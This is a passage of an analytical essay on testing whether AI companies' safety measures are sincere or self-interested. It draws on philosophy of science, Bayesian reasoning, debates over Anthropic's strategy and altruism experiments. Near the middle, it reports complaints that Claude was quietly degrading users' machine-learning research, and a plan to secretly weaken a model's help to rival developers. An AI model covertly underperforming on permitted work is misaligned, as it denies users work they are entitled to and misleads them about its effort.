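This kind of egoism is testable in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism, its supporters could try to show that people soon stop caring about others once caring no longer benefits them. Michael Slote, in *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (1964), thought that the learning theories of the time might help, since they derived all higher motives from basic drives such as hunger and denied that the higher motives could become independent of those drives. According to the encyclopedia, such evidence has not yet appeared. Psychologists have also run experiments on the question. The equivalent test for an AI company would be whether it stays cautious after its customers stop paying for caution.

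David Hume, in *Of Self-love* (1751), separated two claims that cynics still confuse. One is that benevolence is hypocrisy, and that people pretend to be faithful as "a snare to procure trust and confidence". The other is that people are sincere on the surface but unknowingly pursue their own gratification. Applied to a company, the first claim fits the strategic account, while the second is closer to an extreme case of self-serving belief.

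Hypocrisy and self-deception call for different evidence. If the executives are hypocrites, their real plan differs from their public one and might turn up in a memo. If they are deceiving themselves, their memos will express as much worry as their speeches. A critic who predicts a cynical memo, finds only worried ones, and concludes that the executives must have fooled themselves has therefore switched theories. The new theory may be correct, but the critic shouldn't count support for the old one as support for it.

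Hume also doubted that the egoist's deeper claim mattered much in practice. Even if everyone is ultimately selfish, only some people's self-love takes the form of concern for others, and he found this difference between people fairly durable. A cynic about AI has the same problem. A legislator who wants to know which companies would accept a loss for safety isn't helped by hearing that all of them are selfish.

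### From advertising to a benefit nobody can name

Critics of AI companies seldom declare that everything a company does is self-interested by definition. It is easier to reach that position through a series of reasonable suggestions.

The cynic says that the company that withheld its model and lost $40 million did so as advertising. This is a good hypothesis because it rules things out. A company that wants publicity will tell people what it has done while they can still be impressed, and it won't knowingly pay more for publicity than it is worth.

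But suppose the company told nobody, and the story came out three years later in an unrelated lawsuit. The cynic now says the company was trying to please recruits. This is reasonable too, and it leads to new predictions: the company's engineers knew about the decision, recruiters mentioned it to candidates in private, and more of those candidates accepted job offers.

Then it emerges that only nine people knew, that they kept it to themselves, and that the company was laying off staff at the time. The cynic says there must have been some more distant benefit, perhaps a favour to call in, protection against a later scandal, or goodwill with a future government.

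Logic alone can't force a cynic to give up the cynical reading. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out early in the twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction, they also need auxiliary assumptions, such as that their instruments work, and when the prediction fails they can blame one of those instead. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. The hypothesis that a company acts for private benefit predicts nothing in particular until someone adds an auxiliary assumption about what the benefit is.

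Popper accepted that such rescues are always possible, but he thought they lowered a theory's scientific status. That seems too harsh, because some rescues have led to major discoveries. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, worked out where this planet should be, and found Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of the calculations, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit without it. Still, the proposal was reasonable, because astronomers could test it by looking for the planet.

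In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had studied Popper closely, offered a way to tell good rescues of a theory from bad ones. He thought that people should judge a whole research programme instead of a single theory. A research programme has a "hard core" that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they can change. Newton's laws were a hard core, and the existence of Neptune was an assumption in the belt.

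Changing a theory's auxiliary assumptions is legitimate if it leads to new discoveries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two conditions. Each new version of the theory must predict something that the previous version didn't and that neither rival theories nor common opinion would lead anyone to expect, and some of these predictions must come true. Lakatos called a programme that meets both conditions progressive, and one that fails either condition degenerating. His main example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. It happened in Russia, and Marxists explained this only afterwards.

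The cynic's move from advertising to recruits meets the first of these conditions, because without it nobody would have asked what recruiters said to candidates. It fails the second because the recruiters knew nothing. The theory is doing badly at this point, but evidence can still count against it.

The cynical reading stops being testable when the cynic moves from recruits to "some benefit further off". This move also fails the first condition. It gives an investigator nothing new to look for, and no discovery about the company could count against it. The cynic could have changed her mind a second time and pointed to a future benefit while still making a testable claim. For example, she could have said that the company expected a defence contract worth at least $100 million by the following summer, open only to suppliers with no record of releasing dangerous models. That prediction might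 have proved right, like the prediction of Neptune, or wrong, like the prediction of Vulcan, but people would have known how to check it.

### A threat from the government

An example with invented probabilities can give a rough measure of what the cynic gains by being vague. Suppose a government tells an AI company to drop a restriction on how customers may use its model, and threatens to cancel the company's public contracts if it refuses. The company may concede, compromise or refuse. Three observers each write down how likely they think each outcome is.

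One observer thinks the company cares only about money and that the contracts are worth more to it than the restriction. She therefore gives a probability of 0.7 to a concession, 0.25 to a compromise and 0.05 to a refusal. Another observer thinks the company sincerely believes the restriction prevents harm, and gives the same outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

The last observer is an elastic cynic. If the company concedes, he will say it wanted the contracts. If it refuses, he will say it wanted to impress its other customers, and if it compromises, that it wanted a bit of both. He finds all three outcomes equally easy to explain, so he has no reason to expect one more than another. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so he can give only a third to each.

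The company's refusal was 12 times as probable on the sincere theory as on the sharp strategic one (0.6 against 0.05), so it is strong evidence against the sharp theory. But it was only 1.8 times as probable on the sincere theory as on the elastic one (0.6 against 0.33), so it is much weaker evidence against the elastic theory, because the elastic cynic predicted so little.

The table shows what a reader should believe after each outcome if she gave the three theories equal chances beforehand.

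| Theory | Before | After a concession | After a compromise | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp strategic | 33% | 62% | 28% | 5% |
| Sincere | 33% | 9% | 34% | 61% |
| Elastic cynicism | 33% | 29% | 38% | 34% |

Elastic cynicism ends up between 29% and 38% whatever the company does. It comes out slightly ahead after a compromise, which neither of the other observers thought especially likely.

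Elastic cynicism is falsifiable in principle once someone assigns probabilities to the outcomes. Suppose a company faces ten threats and responds as the sincere theory predicts, with six refusals, three compromises and one concession. If the ten decisions are independent, this record favours the sincere theory over the sharp strategic one by more than 700,000 to 1, but over elastic cynicism by only about 7 to 1. A long enough record could eventually provide strong evidence against elastic cynicism, but few companies will have ten such confrontations with governments. If the cynic won't even assign a probability of one third to each outcome, the odds can't be calculated.

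An elastic cynic may adjust his forecast after he sees the outcome. After a concession, he says that it was obvious all along, as if he had given it a probability of 0.7. After a compromise or a refusal, he says only that he can account for it, as if he had given that outcome a probability of one third. The probabilities of the three outcomes then add up to about 1.37, when they should add up to 1. If he bought three lottery tickets at those prices in dollars, and exactly one of them paid a dollar, he would lose about 37 cents every time.

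A specific strategic theory can also survive a refusal. Another critic might know that most of the company's revenue comes from foreign customers who would leave if it gave in, and so might give a refusal a probability of 0.7. After the refusal, her theory does slightly better than the sincere one (0.7 against 0.6), and observers will need other evidence to choose between them. She deserves credit for this result because she made her prediction beforehand. Her theory also commits her to expecting the company to drop the restriction if the foreign customers lose interest in it.

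### What cynics can say in reply

Cynics can fairly object that the cynic who can explain any outcome is a straw man. One critic says AI companies will abandon any principle for a big enough contract, while another says defying a government is excellent marketing. Together these views can explain whatever happens, but they belong to two people who disagree, and each view may be testable on its own. David Sacks attacked the companies from the right and Richard Seymour from the left, and neither should have to defend the other's theory.

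This is a good defence of the critics, but it doesn't help their readers much. Suppose three critics each give a probability of 0.8 to a different outcome and 0.1 to each of the other two. Their forecasts average a third for every outcome, which is the same as the elastic theory. A reader who agrees each time with whichever critic turned out to be right is therefore an elastic cynic, even though none of the critics is. Two of the three should lose credibility each time, and readers will have to keep track of this themselves, since critics who got it wrong have little reason to write about it.

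Cynics can also say that "follow the money" is a research programme in Lakatos's sense rather than a prediction. A journalist who assumes that money explains a safety measure will look at contracts, lobbying records and hiring plans, and may find things that a more trusting colleague would miss. Lakatos was quite lenient towards this sort of stubbornness. He said that scientists don't drop a theory merely because facts contradict it, that a new programme may need decades to produce results, and that it is not dishonest to stick with a degenerating one in the hope of improving it. But he insisted that people "keep the record public", which for cynics would mean counting the benefits they looked for and didn't find as well as the ones they did.

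Cynics might also do better with a smaller hard core. In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, Hugh LaFollette proposed replacing egoism with the more modest thesis that people will keep up an activity only if it serves what they see as their own interest. A cynic could similarly say that a company may take a loss for safety once or twice but won't keep doing so. This gives up the claim that every safety measure is self-interested, but it rules out an expensive restraint that lasts for years and never benefits the company.

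"Follow the money" could instead be a prior, and someone with a very suspicious prior can still have an open mind. Suppose an observer is 95% confident in the sharp strategic theory and gives the remaining 5% to the sincere one. If the company refuses the government's demand, her confidence in the strategic theory should fall to 61%, and a second, independent refusal should lower it to 12%. A second observer sounds more moderate because he is only 60% confident that the company is strategic, but he thinks a strategic company and a sincere one would be equally likely to do anything he could observe, so no refusal will change his confidence.

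Some benefits are hidden. Someone who accused the cigarette companies of deception in 1960 would have been right, but would have had few internal documents to prove it. So if a critic can't point to a benefit, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Hume thought that the obvious explanation of a feeling is usually the right one. He compared explaining grief for a friend by an intricate calculation of self-interest to supposing that the tiny wheels and springs of a watch could move a loaded wagon. His argument is less convincing about companies, which pay people to make intricate calculations. But when several departments carry out a plan together, they usually leave emails, budgets and minutes behind. A critic who can say what sort of document would reveal a hidden benefit to the company has a testable theory, even if nobody will see the documents until a court orders their release.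 If the critic can't describe the benefit at all, even a complete set of the company's files wouldn't settle the matter.

### What a testable cynic would write down

Popper thought the criteria for refuting a theory should be "laid down beforehand". A cynic about an AI company would therefore need to say in advance which private benefit the company is after, how large it is, by when it should arrive, and what the company would do without it.

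Here is an example of a cynical claim that meets these conditions. The company is withholding its model to win contracts from banks. The banks will sign within two years, and the contracts will bring in at least $60 million in profit, compared with the $40 million the company is giving up. If the banks lose interest, the company will release the model within six months, even if the model is no safer.

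Naming the banks prevents the cynic from later switching the explanation to recruits without admitting it. The size of the benefit matters because nearly every safety measure benefits somebody, and a gain of $2 million doesn't explain a sacrifice of $40 million. The date matters because the cynic could otherwise keep postponing the benefit indefinitely. Popper accused astrologers of making their prophecies so vague that they could hardly fail, and an appeal to "long-term reputation" can be similarly hard to refute.

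These three commitments could all prove correct without telling us much about the company's motive, since a sincere company might win the same contracts from the same banks. Unless the cynic also predicts what the company will do when the banks stop paying, the forecast is only about the banks. That prediction is the hardest to check, because the banks may go on paying for years.

But suppose they do stop paying, and six months later the company still hasn't released the model. The cynic can suggest another benefit, and Lakatos would have allowed it, but she should record the failed prediction and give the new benefit a size and a date as well.

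## Is the sincere reading any easier to test?

People who trust AI companies can explain away awkward facts as easily as cynics can. They can say that a company is being careful when it holds a model back, that it needs revenue for safety research when it releases one, and that it is stopping a less careful rival from setting the pace when it releases one early. If they accept whichever explanation fits, their view is as untestable as that of a cynic who does the same.

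But defenders have a real argument for why a company that fears AI would build it, and Anthropic published that argument before it had much revenue to protect.

### Why a frightened company would build what it fears

In *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who study small models might therefore spend years on the wrong problems. Large models are very expensive, so a company that wants to study them needs investors and, before long, customers.

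The other half of the argument is about influence. Dario Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that a company that shows how to build AI responsibly puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Defending this strategy in an October 2026 reply to a critic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that the pressure is "hugely more effective" if the company is "at the frontier". Governments, too, probably listen more to a company with a leading model than to one with good intentions and a mediocre model. If the careful companies dropped out, they would also leave careless companies in the lead.

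A series of reasonable steps can justify almost anything profitable as safety work. Raising money pays for the computers that safety researchers need, racing keeps their research relevant, and releasing a model shows the industry that a careful product can sell. *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a sardonic post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning, offering "A dead company saves nobody" as the reason it was fine for Anthropic to drop a promise to pause.

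A little algebra shows how much trouble this makes for outsiders. On the mixed account, a company takes a safety measure if G + wH > 0, where G is its net private gain, H the harm prevented and w the weight it puts on safety. Now imagine a company that cares only about preventing harm, but believes that every dollar it earns will prevent s dollars of harm later, through research and influence. It takes the measure if

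H + sG > 0, which is the same as G + H/s > 0.

The two rules are identical when w = 1/s.

If s is 2, the sincere company will lose $30 million to prevent $100 million of harm, because it thinks the money would have prevented only $60 million of harm later. It won't lose $90 million to prevent $150 million of harm, because it thinks that money would have prevented $180 million. An outsider would conclude that the company cares half as much about harm to others as about its own profit, even though it doesn't care about profit for its own sake. If s is 50, the company will look almost purely strategic.

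However, s should vary with circumstances. By the company's own reasoning, an extra dollar does less for safety once the company is comfortably ahead of its rivals, and does nothing for safety if it ends up as a dividend. A sincere company with a long lead should therefore become more willing to lose money, while a company that wants the money for itself has no such reason to slow down.

### What does the argument forbid?

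The argument for staying at the frontier used to rule out more than it does now. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes an old podcast interview in which Amodei said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations'. In a 2023 discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter reported hearing from an employee that Anthropic similarly wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research was relevant, but not at the front, where it would speed up the race. Anthropic also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it.

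On that version of the argument, taking the lead would have been a violation. Anthropic has since taken the lead several times, and people who dealt with the company disagree about whether it ever promised not to. One of the charges Amodei responded to in October 2026 was that Anthropic had said "you can't do safety from second place".

A company can make the argument testable by saying in advance when it would stop. Anthropic did this in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to Mowshowitz, the third version of the policy abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.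 Amodei defends the change by saying the company needed flexibility. He may be right, since rivals hadn't made the same promise and a lone pause might have helped only them, but the old policy was useful as a test because it was inflexible.

OpenAI made the same kind of promise in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. The charter left OpenAI to judge which projects qualified, so it's hard to see how an outsider could show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

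Some people inside these companies think the argument has a limit. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a grant-making foundation to work at Anthropic. He thought the technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally. He wished he were more confident that it would.

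A company that races only because others would race without it has a reason to refuse to stop alone, but no reason to resist a rule that would stop everyone. It should want such a rule badly. Critics could therefore look more closely at how a company behaves towards collective limits, which is much better evidence of its sincerity than the fact that it is still racing.

So far that evidence is mixed. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build their successors, and urged its rivals to help create what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls a multilateral arms control regime. Yet by October it had circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden much of state AI law. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and that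 some of its ideas about slowing down were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people take a bill you circulate as what you are asking for.

### The most beautiful coincidence

In June 2026, the technology business analyst Ben Thompson described something between a company that means what it says and one that doesn't, in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. He sympathised with the cynics because Anthropic had called one model too dangerous for the public and then released a version with guardrails two months later, but he didn't think the company was lying.

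Thompson began with what the business needs. Rivals copy leading models and give the copies away, so a company that only sells access to a model may end up selling a commodity. It would do better to deal with users directly and replace the software companies that now stand between them. It also needs records of real work to train better models. Thompson also thought Anthropic wanted control over who else builds advanced AI and how people use it.

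Thompson noticed that Anthropic gave safety as its reason in each case. It began keeping customers' data for 30 days, even for businesses it had promised zero retention, because it wanted to catch people who bypass its safeguards. It said it wouldn't train on the data, but Thompson saw nothing to stop it from changing its mind. It also planned to secretly make its new model worse at helping people develop rival language models, saying this would avoid speeding up reckless developers. It then backed down and said it would openly pass such requests to an older model.

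Thompson thinks these justifications work because, "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications." In his view, the company's leaders really believe that only they take superintelligence seriously enough, and this belief excuses one decision after another. He called it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that the resulting policies are also great for business. The belief also helps with hiring, since researchers can work on the most exciting technology in the world and feel responsible for making it safe. OpenAI, by contrast, was divided internally over whether it was a research lab or a consumer business, and lost many people to Anthropic.

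Thompson drew a comparison with Apple, which has always presented its self-serving decisions as good for its users and has often been right. But people can choose not to buy a phone. He was more afraid of people who are sure of their own good intentions and are building something that could rival the power of a state.

This describes self-serving belief. Thompson's believers aren't lying, so they would have no cynical memos to leak. They also differ from disinterested people, who would reach inconvenient conclusions about as readily as convenient ones. If the data had been commercially worthless, perhaps nobody at Anthropic would have noticed that safety required keeping it. In that case, the sincere account of the policy would be false, even though everyone who defended it was honest.

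Thompson predicted that Anthropic would restrict developers' direct access to its models and sell more finished products of its own, both in the name of safety. He also suspected that it would eventually train on the data it was keeping. In November, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported complaints that Claude was undermining users' machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company was degrading answers while people used the model, but said that it had limited some AI research skills during training. Those limits are consistent with Thompson's theory, but also with a company being afraid of AI progress speeding up. Knowing whether Anthropic's own researchers use a version without the limits would be more informative, although a defender could say that the careful company is the one that should have it.

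His theory is also somewhat flexible. Anthropic had recently fought the US Department of War over limits on using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Thompson took this as a sign that the company wants the final say over its technology. If giving in to a big customer shows a desire for money and refusing shows a desire for power, the theory can explain either choice. It needs to predict which desire will win when they conflict.

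### A motorcycle accident in Texas

Thompson didn't offer direct evidence that anyone's beliefs had shifted to suit their interests. Such evidence would be hard to get, because nobody can rerun Anthropic's history without the money. But economists and psychologists have done something similar with lawsuits.

In the early 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of volunteers 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One volunteer played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same information. Before bargaining, each wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement and guessed what a real judge had awarded. They earned a small bonus if their guess was close, so they had a reason to be honest.

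Even so, volunteers playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those playing the driver, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. They were paid to answer accurately, so the gap is harder to explain as a bargaining tactic.

In a version published in 1995, the researchers varied when people learned which side they were on. When the volunteers knew before reading the testimony, the two sides' guesses of the judge's award differed by about $18,500, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they found out after reading it, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Everyone knew their side and had the same kind of stake in the result by the time they bargained, so the difference between the groups was whether they knew their side while making sense of the facts.

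More information doesn't necessarily help. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Leigh Thompson and George Loewenstein (1992) studied simulated wage negotiations and found that people's views of a fair deal favoured their own side. Strikes lasted longer when this bias was larger, and giving people background information about the dispute made the bias worse. AI executives have a lot of background information, which may give them more material to support a convenient conclusion.

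Warning people about the bias didn't help much either. Volunteers warned by Babcock and Loewenstein expected the bias in their opponents but didn't correct their own judgments. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) had more success asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case before they bargained, which cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. An AI company could do the equivalent by publishing the best case it can make against its own strategy.

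These experiments were short and had only a few dollars at stake, so we can't infer from them how much self-interest has biased anyone's beliefs at a company worth hundreds of billions. Executives have much more money at stake, but they also have years to reconsider and critics who point out their mistakes. The experiments do show that honest people with the same facts can reach different conclusions that favor their own interests, which is enough to make Thompson's theory possible.

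### Beliefs that are older than the money

If having a stake in AI distorts how people read the facts, the beliefs they formed before they had that stake are better evidence of what they would think without it. Company leaders' belief that AI is dangerous does fairly well by this standard. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was a lead author of a well-known 2016 paper on accidents in AI systems, years before Anthropic existed. Both men already worked in technology and so had some interests at stake, but neither had a leading AI company to promote.

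The belief that a particular company should be in the lead is different. Nobody could hold it about Anthropic before the company existed, and Anthropic's people seem to have become more comfortable with leading as the company became more successful. In *Anthropic*, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the company's 2023 statement didn't discuss anyone's incentives, though its founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to accelerate.

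One innocent explanation is that Amodei learned from running a company. He says he has learned the value of being at the frontier repeatedly. One way to tell whether he was learning or changing his views to suit the business is to check whether the lessons ever go against the business. At least one did, since it led him to call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. That is some evidence of learning, although slowing down together would hurt Anthropic's business less than slowing down alone.

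The sincere reading is also easier to test if people write down their views before they join a company. Carlsmith had published many of his, and said he felt lucky to have done so, because working at Anthropic might distort his thinking. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. If his estimate of the danger falls over the next few years, outsiders can compare his new arguments with the old ones and judge whether something other than his new employer explains the change.

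Another approach is to name the belief a decision depends on. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* recounts a conversation with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, about the chance that making superintelligent AI safe would require a pause of ten years or more. Both agreed that a 15% chance would matter a great deal to the company's strategy, but Hatfield-Dodds put it at about 5%. The essay expresses a suspicion that Anthropic's staff have biased reasons for their low estimates, but admits that making an overwhelming case against them has been harder than expected. Self-interest could easily bias such an estimate without being detected, because the company's strategy depends on whether the chance is closer to 5% or 15%, and no available evidence settles that.

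### Do the leaders act on what they say they believe?

Critics can't observe a company's motives, but they can check whether its conduct fits its professed beliefs. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement charging that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". A company that accepted the stay-at-the-frontier argument would do both, even though they sound contradictory.

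For example, suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if her company keeps racing and a 22% chance if it drops out. Racing would be consistent with her beliefs, and would still be if the figures were 60% and 62%, because the decision depends on how much her company changes the risk, not on how high the risk is. But a small bias can reverse the answer. If an unbiased estimate of the risk with her company racing were 23%, and the estimate for dropping out were still 22%, she would be increasing the risk while sincerely believing she was reducing it.

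Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a longtime critic of the AI companies, proposed a better test in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares 2026, writing as So8res). He was sure that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone, because they expect to do it more safely than others, takes on a duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances", though he wasn't sure whether building it is moral at all. Under this test, people who say they can't stop the technology from being built should be trying very hard to get someone else to stop it.

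Soares thinks Anthropic fails here. He cites a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon wasn't mainly worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately. Soares says the closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". The frontier argument doesn't explain this response well, because a company that wants the world to stop a race has good reason to answer plainly.

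Anthropic's defenders can point to the June report, the call to slow down and the company's support for regulation when it was politically risky. Amodei might also think the risk is lower than Soares thinks it is, in which case the answer was honest and the duty is less urgent. One evasive answer on television isn't much evidence of a company's motives. Soares's test lacks a list, agreed before anyone looked at the record, of what a company would do if it were trying as hard as it could.

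In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) defends companies against a stricter standard, that they must stop unilaterally and raise awareness even if others keep racing. He prefers a global pause but wants a backup in case it never happens. Under the backup plan, careful companies would get as far ahead as they could, then agree to stop for as long as their joint lead lasted and spend that time on safety research. A company that follows this plan will look reckless until it stops, but the plan is testable because it requires the company to stop.

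A consistency test mostly catches people who are lying or haven't thought things through. It is much worse at catching self-serving belief. Someone whose estimates have drifted until they justify the business will act consistently with them and pass the test.

### Inferring the plan from the conduct

Mowshowitz finds Anthropic "a frustrating company" because he thinks it has made substantial sacrifices to take bold stands but has also done things that deeply disappointed him. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the critic Amodei replied to, had listed nine of these disappointments, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, the weaker scaling policy and the draft bill.

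Amodei answered with his own list, which included the delayed release of a powerful model, strict filters against biological weapons and the refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He described the spending as ordinary business and accepted that the company could have handled the bill and some other matters better. He argued that the costly safety measures far outweighed Calvin's examples. Mowshowitz agreed that the measures were costly and didn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he suspected that other considerations had compelled Anthropic to adopt several of them.

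We can't draw an overall conclusion from two lists like these without some idea of what the company is trying to do. In the LessWrong essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) tries to infer this from the company's behaviour, as economists infer people's preferences from what they buy. CA23 thinks Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, and that it will then pause, use up its lead on safety research, and build something far more powerful in the hope of ending the danger permanently.

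CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed but first makes a decent case for it. The strategy is one of very few plans that anyone has laid out in full. Commercial success gives a company influence over policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If the danger of AI escaping control turned out to be negligible, the strategy might be the best available.

This plan is hard to infer from conduct because Anthropic has so far carried out only the racing part. A company that intends to pause just before building systems it can't control would have made many of the same decisions up to now as one that intends to win. To conclude that Anthropic intends to pause, CA23 has to rely on what the company's people say or give them some credit. Even the trigger for the pause is vague, because Anthropic itself decides which systems it can control.

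CA23 also predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead when the time comes. If so, the company could reasonably skip the pause because its lead was too short, and its record would look the same as that of a company that had never meant to pause.

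## How have researchers told mixed motives apart in other fields?

Psychologists who study kindness have the same problem as anyone trying to guess whether an AI company would really pause. A person who helps a stranger often gains something by it, and the help looks the same whether or not she did it for the gain. Batson and Shaw's *Evidence for Altruism* (1991) compares judging a motive from a single act to solving "one equation with two unknowns".

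They illustrated the solution with an office flirtation. One morning Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who is homely but rich. Frank wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert that weekend. After lunch, Suzie finds that her father has sent her two tickets. If she then walks coolly past Frank to invite John, Frank can conclude that she was after the concert. The tickets gave her the concert but changed nothing about Frank, so if she had been interested in him, she still would be.

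To find a motive, an observer therefore lists the goals an act might serve, then looks for situations in which the person can reach one goal without the others. Batson and Shaw also warned against treating a large sacrifice as proof of selflessness, because some rewards grow with the sacrifice. A soldier who dives on a grenade may be escaping a lifetime of shame, and people admire martyrs more than small donors. Similarly, an AI company that gives up $1 billion for safety can expect more praise than one that gives up $10 million.

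### Elaine and the electric shocks

An old cynical theory holds that people help those who are suffering because the sight of suffering upsets them. If so, they should be just as happy to walk away. C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this in a 1981 experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes in detail.

Each of 44 students watched what she thought was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random while working on a task. Elaine, an actor on tape, appeared to find the shocks very unpleasant and explained that a childhood trauma had made her sensitive to them. The assistant giving the shocks then suggested that the observer might be willing to take Elaine's place.

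The researchers varied two things. Some students could go home if they refused, while the others would have to watch eight more rounds. They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of the students, her values and interests closely matched their own, which tends to make people feel more for a victim. For the other half, her values and interests were very different from theirs.

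| Share who offered to take the shocks | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student | 91% | 82% |

The students who had little in common with Elaine behaved as the cynic would expect. Most of them helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but few helped when they could leave. Most of the students who resembled her helped in both cases.

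A student's offer to take the shocks is much better evidence of sympathy when she has an easy way to avoid making it. Suppose an observer initially thinks she is equally likely to have read either questionnaire. If she offers when she would otherwise have to keep watching, the observer should put the chance that she read the sympathetic one at 56%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If she offers when she could have gone home, the chance rises to 83%, a ratio of about 5.

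There were only 11 students in each group, so the 18% is two people. But the result has held up fairly well. In-Mind's *Altruism*, which argues Batson's side, counts more than half a dozen experiments that used the same logic and found the same pattern.

In one of Batson's later experiments, the researchers tried to break the pattern by telling students that the shocks would be the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a good deal of sympathy were then more inclined to help when they couldn't easily leave, as the mixed account would predict. Anyone who had seen only this experiment might have concluded that the students never cared about the victim.

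### The cynics try again

Batson's critics mostly kept their cynical reading testable. Each time, they named a different private benefit, which researchers could then remove in an experiment.

One objection is that students who left the room might keep thinking about what they had seen, so the sympathetic ones might have helped to spare themselves the memory. In 2009 Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easily people expected to forget the victim. Those with more empathy helped more even when they expected to forget easily.

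Robert Cialdini suggested in 1987 that empathy makes people sad, and that they help to cheer themselves up. He and his colleagues gave some participants a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they would believe that helping couldn't improve it. Among these people, empathy no longer led to more help, which was good evidence for his theory. Batson's group then told some participants that they would soon have an experience that would cheer them up whether they helped or not. On Cialdini's theory they had lost their reason to help, but those with high empathy still helped.

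These results conflict, possibly because a strange pill distracts people from the victim. Dovidio and colleagues (1990) ran a study without the pill. They told participants about a young woman with two problems and encouraged them to imagine how she felt about one. This made participants more willing to help with that problem but not with the other. Someone who only wanted cheering up should have found helping with either problem about equally useful, so the result supports Batson.

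Another possible motive for helping was fear of blame. Fultz and colleagues (1986) gave students notes from Janet, a lonely newcomer hoping to find a friend, and later asked whether they would spend time with her. Some students knew that both Janet and the experimenter would learn of a refusal. To convince the others that nobody would find out, the researchers used sealed envelopes and anonymous questionnaires, and promised that Janet wouldn't hear that anyone had been asked. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than those who hadn't, whether or not others would learn of a refusal.

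Even this doesn't fully remove the audience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many people believe in a God who sees everything and punishes the unkind, and sealed envelopes wouldn't make them feel unobserved. It also notes that someone might help Janet because of a rule they learned growing up, without hoping for a reward or having any special concern for her. Similarly, an engineer at a company might delay a model because the policy requires it.

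In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues argued that the helping Batson attributed to empathy came from a feeling of oneness with the victim. They measured oneness partly by asking people to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. But feeling close to Elaine isn't the same as mistaking her for yourself, and Batson's group again found an effect of empathy after correcting what it saw as flaws in the method. In 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the basic link between empathy and helping in a preregistered online study of 680 people.

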